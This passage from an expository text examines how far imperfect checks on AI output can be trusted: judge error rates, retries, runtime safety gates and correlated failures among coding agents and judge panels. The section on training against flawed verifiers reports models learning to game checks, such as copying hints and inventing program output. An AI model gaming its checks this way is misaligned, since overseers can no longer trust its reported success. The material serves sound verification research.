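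Judges do less well when the output is a long argument designed to look convincing. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) summarises findings from mathematics. On a test that gives models false theorems, the strongest model still returned a "proof" about 29% of the time. Some model judges have given nearly perfect marks to demonstrably false derivations. A language model also compared the translated specifications in the vericoding benchmark with their originals, but it apparently missed some poor translations.

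Koren tried three ways of organising the work on one problem in economic theory, the design of incentives for honest grading:

- One model wrote a careful proof by itself.
- One model proposed results and a model from another company tried to refute them, while a human sorted the objections and simulations tested the formulas.
- A team of agents worked on separate parts, and a reviewer had to approve each result.

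The second arrangement caught three of its own false claims, and the reviewer in the third rejected a whole part of the project. The single model's proof looked the most finished, although it had been checked the least. Koren describes this as a single worked example by one person, and the resulting mathematics remains unverified. The example therefore shows that a hostile reviewer can catch real errors, but it doesn't show how many the reviewer misses.

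The judge's instructions probably matter a good deal. Asking "Is this proof correct?" invites agreement, while asking for a counterexample gives the judge something definite to produce, which a small program may be able to check. Similarly, a hospital could ask the judge to quote the sentence in the chart that contradicts a letter. If the judge quotes one, a simple search can confirm that the sentence exists, and a doctor can decide in a few seconds whether it matters. If it doesn't, the letter has passed a weak check, which is more or less reliable depending on how often the judge misses real errors.

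### What does not carry over

The strongest checks all start from an exact statement of the property to be checked, and many properties of text have no exact statement that people agree on. Two doctors may disagree about whether a letter is clear, or whether it frightens the patient more than necessary. They could write down a substitute, such as a maximum sentence length or a list of alarming words, and a program could enforce it perfectly, but they could still disagree about whether the resulting letters were clear.

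Disagreement among experts also limits what one can measure, because counting false acceptances requires knowing which outputs break the requirement. If experts agree on only 80% of letters, nobody can establish that a judge is right 99% of the time. One can measure how often the judge agrees with the majority of experts, which may be good enough for many purposes but doesn't establish how often the judge is right.

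A second advantage of checking proofs rather than text is that rejecting a proof does almost no harm. If Lean had rejected the Riemann proof, the problem would have stayed open, as it had been since 1859. But someone who has forgotten when they took a dose of medicine may ask a chatbot at night whether to take another. If the gate blocks the answer, they still have to decide, and they may guess. Blocking a wrong answer helps them only if something better takes its place, such as an approved leaflet or a pharmacist on the telephone.

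Even "hold" and "escalate" are safe only while the situation allows a delay. Misra and colleagues point out that a response to a loss of cooling can arrive after the reactor has crossed a safety boundary. In their framework, the plant's profile therefore sets how far ahead consequences are predicted, so that a model cannot shorten that period and miss a delayed disaster. Similarly, a gate that sends every uncertain sepsis case to a specialist could be deadly in a hospital where the next specialist arrives in the morning, though it might be sensible where one is on duty.

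## How far an imperfect check can be trusted

Most checks on code and text sometimes accept a wrong output. A hospital that relies on such a check needs to know how likely an accepted draft is to be right, which depends on both the model and the check.

### The chance that an accepted output is correct

Three numbers determine this chance:

- p, the generator's success rate, is the share of its outputs that are correct;
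- t, the true acceptance rate, is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts;
- f, the false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts.

Of all outputs, a share pt is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The chance that an accepted output is correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the check accepts every correct draft (t = 1) and 5% of the wrong ones (f = 0.05). If the model gets 20% of its drafts right, then out of 1,000 drafts the check accepts 200 correct ones and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of accepted drafts are correct. If the model gets only 2% right, the check accepts 20 correct drafts and 49 wrong ones, so only 29% of accepted drafts are correct. The check is the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot judge how far to trust an accepted draft just from a vendor's claim that its check catches 95% of errors.

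The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that an accepted draft is correct equal the odds that any draft is correct multiplied by t/f. Here t/f is 20, so odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become 20 to 49. Halving f therefore helps as much as doubling the odds that the model is right. False rejections matter less than false acceptances. With p = 0.2, a check that also rejects a fifth of the correct drafts lowers the probability that an accepted draft is correct from 83% to 80%, while doubling f to 10% lowers it to 71%.

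Error rates vary widely between checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks used to train or evaluate language models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If a generator were right 20% of the time, only 38% of the answers the second checker accepted would be correct.

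A weak generator needs an extremely good check. For 99% of accepted drafts to be correct when p = 0.02, f must be about 1 in 4,850 or lower. By the 3/n rule from testing, demonstrating this requires the check to reject every one of about 14,500 drafts that somebody has confirmed to be wrong. Because f is an average, the result holds only for the mix of drafts tested.

### What retries change

When the check rejects a draft, the hospital can ask the model for another, which makes it more likely that some draft will pass. On a single problem with independent samples, every try has the same p, t and f, so a draft accepted on the fiftieth try is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

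Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that the check accepts any one draft. A system that keeps trying until something passes needs 1/s tries on average, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show. If it stops after at most N tries, its chance of returning a correct draft is

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This formula comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026). Its first factor is the trust formula again, and its second is the chance that at least one draft passes.

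For the model that is right 2% of the time, s is 0.069. With one try, the system returns a correct draft in 2% of cases, a wrong one in 5%, and nothing in the remaining 93%, which go to a doctor. With 10 tries, it returns a correct draft in 15% of cases and a wrong one in 36%. With 50 tries, the figures are 28% and 69%. No number of tries can raise the share of correct drafts above 29%.

Retries do more damage when some problems are harder than others. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The language model gets 87% of its programs right on the easy tasks, which are 58% of the total, and 13% right on the hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the first four tries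 on 1,000 tasks gives:

| Try | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 38% |

The model writes a correct program for most of the easy tasks on its first try. Of the tasks that still have no accepted program after that, 83% are hard, so programs accepted on later tries are mostly for tasks the model usually gets wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two tries. If it does twice as much harm, one try is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, it is better not to use the model.

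### Weaker models and unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues also tested whether a weak model could match a strong one through repeated attempts. On two programming benchmarks, they accepted a program if it passed the original unit tests, then used much larger sets of hidden tests to judge whether it was correct. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that were wrong. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

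Stroebl and colleagues then penalized each wrong program four times as much as they rewarded a correct one. The best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. The models are now old, and much of the gap between weak and strong ones came from tasks with poor tests. But the limit on retrying applies to any generator whose check sometimes accepts wrong answers. A sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, so mathematicians can let an AI try a formal proof as often as they like.

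A stronger model can also make the check worse. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that were wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, Iyengar's rates imply that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, against 97% of the strong model's. The strong model does better because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch. A hospital that upgrades its model should therefore measure f again, because the old figure may be much too low.

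### A guarantee that does not depend on the generator

The trust formula contains p, so it must be recalculated for every new model. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask what a gate must do for its guarantee to hold for any model.

They begin with a generator that has only bad proposals. The gate tests each one separately, with f = 0.05, and the first to pass takes effect. If the test errors are independent, the chance that a bad proposal gets through within k tries is

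1 − 0.95^k

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The generator doesn't need to be hostile, since it only has to keep trying. Independence matters here. If the gate makes the same mistake on every proposal or on none, the chance stays at 0.05. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the chance is kf, which reaches 0.5 after 10 tries and 1 after 20.

The proposed remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. Suppose the gate measures the free road ahead of the car again for each proposal, with some random error. A planner that keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s² will sooner or later get a measurement that is too long, and the gate will let the car accelerate. The gate can instead work out a range that should contain the true distance and speed, certify only the accelerations that are safe for every value in that range, and check every proposal for that moment against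 the same set. If the range does contain the true values, every certified acceleration is safe, and repeating a proposal does not make a crash more likely.

Let A be the certified set and V(x) the set of actions that are safe in the true state x and leave the fallback available. The gate has to limit the probability that A contains any action outside V(x). Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest chance any generator has of getting an unsafe proposal carried out. No generator can get an unsafe action through if every action in A is safe, but one that knows the true state can pick an unsafe action whenever A contains one. Neither p nor the number of tries appears in the result, so a developer can retrain or replace the model without redoing the argument.

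For a run of many decisions, the bound is

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

where

- Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated range;
- εₜ is the chance that, at decision t, the gate certifies an action that is not safe for the whole range;
- η is the chance that the engineers' advance analysis fails, including their analysis of the fallback.

The bound assumes that the generator cannot bypass the gate and that nothing the generator reports can make the gate's test less strict. If the gate skipped the test whenever the generator reported high confidence, a bad generator could avoid the test by always reporting high confidence.

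The sum in the middle can grow quickly. If εₜ is one in a million and a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, the sum alone reaches 3.6% in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the certified set with a deterministic calculation, which can make every εₜ zero. The remaining risk then comes from the state estimate and the advance analysis.

Their paper is theoretical and does not explain how to find the safe actions. For some checks this is easy. A program that compares orders with the recorded allergies effectively certifies all orders without a recorded conflict, and it gives the same result however often the model resubmits an order. But nobody can compute the set of all good letters to a patient, so a hospital that uses a model judge for letters could limit the number of tries instead. By the worst-case figure of kf, ten tries with f at most 0.005 keep the risk for each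 letter at or below 5%. This holds only if f is that low for every wrong letter the generator might write, which an average over a test set does not show.

### Situations that look the same to the gate

Certifying a set does not help if the gate lacks the information to choose it well. Suppose two patients have identical charts, but one has a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded. The gate will admit a penicillin order equally often for both. If it may admit the allergic patient's order at most 1% of the time, it can admit the other patient's order at most 1% of the time, even though that patient needs the drug.

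Wan and colleagues prove a general version. Take two situations and an action that is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest allowed probability that the gate certifies the action in the second situation, where it is unsafe, and β is the highest allowed probability that it fails to certify the action in the first, where it is safe. δ measures how well the gate's information separates the two situations, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. The gate certifies the action with probability at most α in the second situation, and its probability of doing so in the first can be at most δ higher. Since that probability must be at least 1 − β, it follows that 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

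In the hospital, α and β can both be low only if δ is high. The staff can raise δ by asking patients about allergies, but not by having a better language model read the same chart. Suppose they ask, and every allergic patient says so, but 10% of the others wrongly believe they are allergic. Then δ is 0.9, and a gate that never admits penicillin for an allergic patient can admit it for at most 90% of the others.

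Such wards can still be safe despite the theorem. The gate can allow a different antibiotic that suits both patients, or send the case to a doctor. The hospital can also prevent the dangerous situation, for example by testing everyone for the allergy on admission. Each of these options requires something besides a better rule for reading the chart.

### Training a generator against the check

So far we have treated f as fixed, but it can change a great deal if developers also use the check for training. If the check supplies the rewards in reinforcement learning, a wrong output that passes gets the same reward as a correct one.

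Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. Their check looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would always pass. They started from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that pass and 40% answers that fail. After 20 rounds of training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

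Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would have thought the training was a great success. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot in general reveal such a failure, because it would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. More information about correctness can help. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of the final answers were right. Auditing a random quarter of them instead gave 95.2%.

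The hint made cheating very easy, so these numbers don't predict what happens in ordinary training. The outcome also depends on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell steadily when half were wrong but rose when only a tenth were.

A check with a low error rate at the start of training can still fail later. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a check that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models learned to begin their answers with it and mostly continued to calculate properly, though they ended up less accurate than with a correct check. When the word was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Random errors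 do much less harm, because a model cannot learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and the model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the errors.

Real checks with gaps don't always cause a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that with ordinary, incomplete unit tests, the training reward rose by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out tests barely changed, so the reward was misleading but the model did not get worse.

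Training a model against a check makes Wan and colleagues' worst-case generator more realistic, since the model may learn which wrong outputs pass. If the hospital's vendor has used a check as the training reward, a high pass rate on that check is weak evidence that the drafts are good. The hospital should measure f on the trained model's own mistakes, using people or a different check to identify those mistakes.

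### When better checking is worth more than more sampling

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on more drafts or on a better check. For the model that is right 2% of the time, with t = 1, the options compare as follows:

| Tries | False acceptance rate | Returns a correct draft | Returns a wrong draft | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| 20 | 5% | 22% | 54% | 24% |
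| 10 | 2.5% | 16% | 20% | 63% |
| 50 | 5% | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| 100 | 5% | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 40% | 49% | 10% |

At 10 tries, doubling the number of tries produces more correct drafts than halving f. At 50, something nearly always passes already, so further tries add almost nothing and a better check helps much more. But even at 10 tries, doubling the tries increases wrong drafts from 36% to 54%, while halving f cuts them to 20%, so improving the check is the better choice when wrong drafts are dangerous.

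A useful rule is to compare f, the check's false acceptance rate, with p, the share of outputs that are correct. If the two are about equal and both small, roughly half of accepted outputs are wrong, and improving the check should come first. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), which studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems, reports results that fit this rule. Using a related model's past results to choose which problem to attempt next raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain survived a false rejection rate of 20% but almost vanished at a false acceptance rate of 5%.

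Iyengar used stored results from 26 models, most of them a few years old, to compare ways of dividing computation. Given enough tries, Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer for 98% of 128 mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time, so the bottleneck was choosing among the answers.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates p, t and f from a small set of labelled examples and then chooses the models, the number of tries and the amount of checking. In each setting, a version of it came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting.

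More checking did not always help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, replacing one call to a model judge with the majority of nine calls raised success by 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points with 4, 16 and 64 candidate answers. On MATH-500 it made almost no difference. The nine calls accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so the ratio of these rates, t/f, fell slightly. Extra calls make accepted answers more trustworthy only if they raise that ratio, and they can't raise it much if most of them accept the same wrong answers.

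A check can lower the score when only one attempt is allowed. On a set of real software problems, an agent solved 32.5% without a check and 25.1% when a model judge had to approve its work, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's method therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more. But this scoring treats a missing answer as just as bad as a wrong one. In the hospital, a rejected draft goes to a doctor, while a wrong draft that is accepted may reach a patient, so checking even a single draft can be well worth doing despite rejecting some correct ones.

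## Whether checks and generators fail independently

A hospital whose check accepts 5% of wrong drafts might add a second check with the same error rate. The pair will accept 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of wrong drafts only if the checks fail independently. People also assume independence when they take a check's error rate measured on one set of mistakes and apply it to a particular generator's mistakes.

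Two components fail independently if learning that one has failed on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure probabilities. Common-mode failures raise the probability of both failing above that product.

Developers cannot directly make programs fail independently, but they can diversify the designs, for example by using different algorithms or programming languages, and keep teams apart so that they don't copy each other's mistakes. Even then, two very different programs may fail on the same inputs.

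### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this should be expected. Imagine a large population of programmers who could each write the same program. For every input x, let θ(x) be the share of their programs that fail on x. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

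P(one given program fails) = average of θ(x) = p

P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

The variance is zero only if θ(x) is the same for every input, so independence requires every input to be equally hard.

Suppose programs are written without copying from one another, and half of them fail on a certain 2% of inputs while none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is fifty times as often. This is because one program fails only if the input is among the hard 2%, where the other program's chance of failing is 50% instead of 1%.

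Making the programs more reliable doesn't solve the problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would be more than 100,000 times as reliable as one program, but it is only about 100 times as reliable. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty, because hardly any data existed.

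They also proved that voting lowers the average failure rate if no input causes more than half of the programs in the population to fail. If 60% of programs fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

The theorem describes pairs drawn at random from one population, but a particular pair can do better. If one dosing program fails only for small children and another only for the elderly, they never fail together. Choosing components with different weaknesses may therefore make them fail together less often than independent components would, but building the same thing twice does not reliably produce different weaknesses.

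### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

N-version programming means running several versions of a program and taking the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran a large test of its main assumption, that the versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

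The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They counted a test as a failure if any of the program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language models. They ran 23 models in five coding tools and asked each to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the 200 screening tests.

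| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, out of a million | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |

The 1986 paper doesn't give the expected number, which comes from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Both experiments rule out independence. In the 1986 experiment, two inputs each caused eight of the 27 programs to fail.

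In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so separating the students did not stop them from making the same mistakes. One shared fault was in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. But programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds. This caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but more than one of these programs failed on the same input only eight times.

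The coding agents mostly shared one mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly reject a circle of radius 6.

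Changing the coding tool or the language often made no difference. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of faults, where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle, but the circle mistake looks more like a geometry error.

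Voting still reduced the average number of failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that the average fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Most of this improvement came from one very bad program. Its 10,469 failures contribute 218 to the average of 387 failures per program, and nearly all of them disappear when two better programs outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the circle fault, which several programs shared. The published totals imply that about 18 of the 48 programs had this fault and that it affected 419 inputs. On those inputs, a randomly chosen program is wrong 38% of the time, and a vote among three randomly chosen programs is wrong 31% of the time.

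### Less than half the promised gain

Both experiments used the same small problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three prompt styles. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. On average, 88% of single programs were correct, compared with 90% of votes among three programs and 91% of votes among five.

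They then calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent. Voting achieved a fraction of 0.43 of that gain with three programs and 0.44 with five. The fraction depended mainly on whether the programs came from the same model:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
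| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The independence calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from differences in difficulty, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. Failures were also more correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, compared with 72% on unusual ones. This is a problem for a hospital, which most wants a second opinion on unusual patients.

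No combination of models beat the best single model. Votes that combined GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were right on 97% of problems, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. The study excluded the largest models and problems that were very easy or very hard for the models used to select them, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the arrangement mattered. Someone who looked only at the test results would have thought the programs had many different faults.

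### Panels of model judges

Language models can also share errors when they answer questions or judge each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would probably match more often than chance. But wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

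A model that grades another model's answers by comparing them with its own will mark a wrong answer as right if it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hospital's judge does much the same when it compares a letter with a chart. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

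9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge clearly beat the panel. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the pairs on which people disagreed accounted for at most about a third of the loss, which suggests that some questions are hard for models in particular.

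### Two judges and one false claim

Consider two judges who each decide whether to accept a false claim. Let E₁ be 1 if the first judge wrongly accepts it and 0 otherwise, and define E₂ in the same way for the second judge. Their error rates are p₁ and p₂. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is

P(both accept) − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives the formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

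P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. The correlation adds 0.25 × √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 1.6 percentage points, which raises the rate to about 2.1%, more than four times the rate under independence. The rate can never exceed 5%, the error rate of the better judge.

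The formula also shows why a check's average error rate can mislead. Suppose the model with the 5% error rate writes letters, and the one with the 10% error rate checks them. Of the false claims that the writer accepts as true, the checker also accepts 2.1/5, or about 43%, instead of 10%. The hospital can find this out only by testing the checker on the writer's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of judges drawn from 15 open models in five families. They read a model's verdict either from its yes-or-no answer or from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual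 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

Lower correlation helps so little partly because about half of the shared errors come from the first term, p₁p₂. Two judges with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.36 both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while instead reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Replacing one judge with a less accurate one from another company can therefore easily increase shared errors, even if it lowers the correlation.

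These results are compatible with the larger benefit that Nogueira and colleagues found from mixing models. They compared programs from one model with programs from several, while Gorbett and colleagues always paired different models and tested whether it mattered if the models were related. Using a second model seems to help, but getting it from a different company adds little.

Gorbett and colleagues had the models judge fixed claims with written reasoning turned off. The models' errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

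### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Measuring these error rates normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing this. They gave both judges two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

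Suppose the two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of these, they also both accept the true claim, so the test reveals the error. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true claim, so the test cannot prove a shared error. If both reject it, their verdicts look the same as if both had judged correctly.

With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their answers, depending on the dataset. It revealed a smaller share for most of the probes, which had learned from both claims in each pair and so rarely gave contradictory answers. A judge can therefore do better on this test by becoming more consistent, without becoming more accurate.

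More unlabelled data cannot reveal the remaining errors without further assumptions. If we swapped which claim in each pair was true, every agreement on the truth would become a shared error, but the verdicts would be the same. The test also fails on badly written pairs. "The patient takes aspirin" and "The patient takes ibuprofen" can both be true, so accepting both is not necessarily a mistake.

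### Why redundancy can still be worthwhile

Voting reduced failures in these experiments, though some people read them as showing that redundancy doesn't work. Those readers have a point, because correlated errors make it wrong to multiply error rates, which matters most for claims of very high reliability. In the example with two judges, the claimed false acceptance rate of 0.5% is too low by a factor of four. But adding the second judge still cuts the rate from 5% to 2.1% if the hospital requires both to accept. When every judge must accept, adding another can never increase the false acceptance rate, though it will usually increase false rejections.

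Knight and Leveson wrote that their result meant only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it doesn't work. They suggested waiting for more evidence before using it where lives depend on it.

A gate can also switch to a safe fallback when two programs disagree, rather than take a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control wing surfaces. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. This works well where a safe fallback exists, because a wrong output gets through only if both programs produce nearly the same wrong output.

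Kohli's results show what a hospital might gain from this. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote on all pairs. Sending the other 681 pairs to people would therefore remove many errors. But if the judges' errors had been independent, 99.99% of the unanimous verdicts would have been right, and a hospital that assumed that accuracy would stop checking them.

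Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for very low failure rates, testing cannot show that two programs are independent enough. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 runs. By the rule of 3/n, about 300,000 tests without a failure can support that claim. Independence would then imply a joint failure rate of one in 10 billion, but confirming that rate directly would take 30 billion tests, and a team that could run that many would not need to assume independence.

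### Making failures less alike

The theorem by Wan and colleagues implies that a second model that reads the same chart cannot catch an allergy that nobody recorded, but a nurse who asks the patient may, because asking can provide different information.

A check sometimes works better with less information. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, for example, judged the evidence better without the history of the run. A generator's explanation may also mislead a judge that reads it before looking at the chart.

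There is only weak evidence that checks fail independently when they read a model's internal activity. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, switching from the models' answers to probes of their internal activity reduced the share of false claims accepted by both judges from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from better accuracy, while the correlation between the judges was about the same (0.28 with probes and 0.25 with answers). This isn't very surprising, since the activity comes from the same model reading the same claim and contains no new facts about the world.

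A program could check the circle problem by a different method, trying many possible centres and testing whether all three points lie close enough to one of them. It would be slow, but its author would have no reason to calculate the circle through all three points, so it would probably avoid the coding agents' mistake.

Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) automated a version of this idea in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*. Their method has a model solve a related problem that is likely to need a different algorithm, such as the original problem in reverse. For example, one program might turn a dosing schedule into written instructions, and another might turn the instructions back into a schedule. If the final schedule differs from the original, at least one of the programs is wrong.

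In one example, GPT-4o wrote a correct program in only 7% of attempts, while the most common wrong behaviour appeared in 23%, so choosing the most common behaviour would have picked a wrong program. The paper's method found a correct one. Across two benchmarks, it raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% over methods such as having the model write tests or a specification.

They also show why a specification from the same model may not help. One task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. The model wrote a program that always chose equal numbers, then wrote a specification with the same mistake, so the specification accepted the program. Reversing the problem makes shared mistakes less likely, but the model can still misread the task in the same way both times. Many tasks, such as summarizing a patient's chart in a letter to the family doctor, are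 also hard to reverse because the output omits some of the input.

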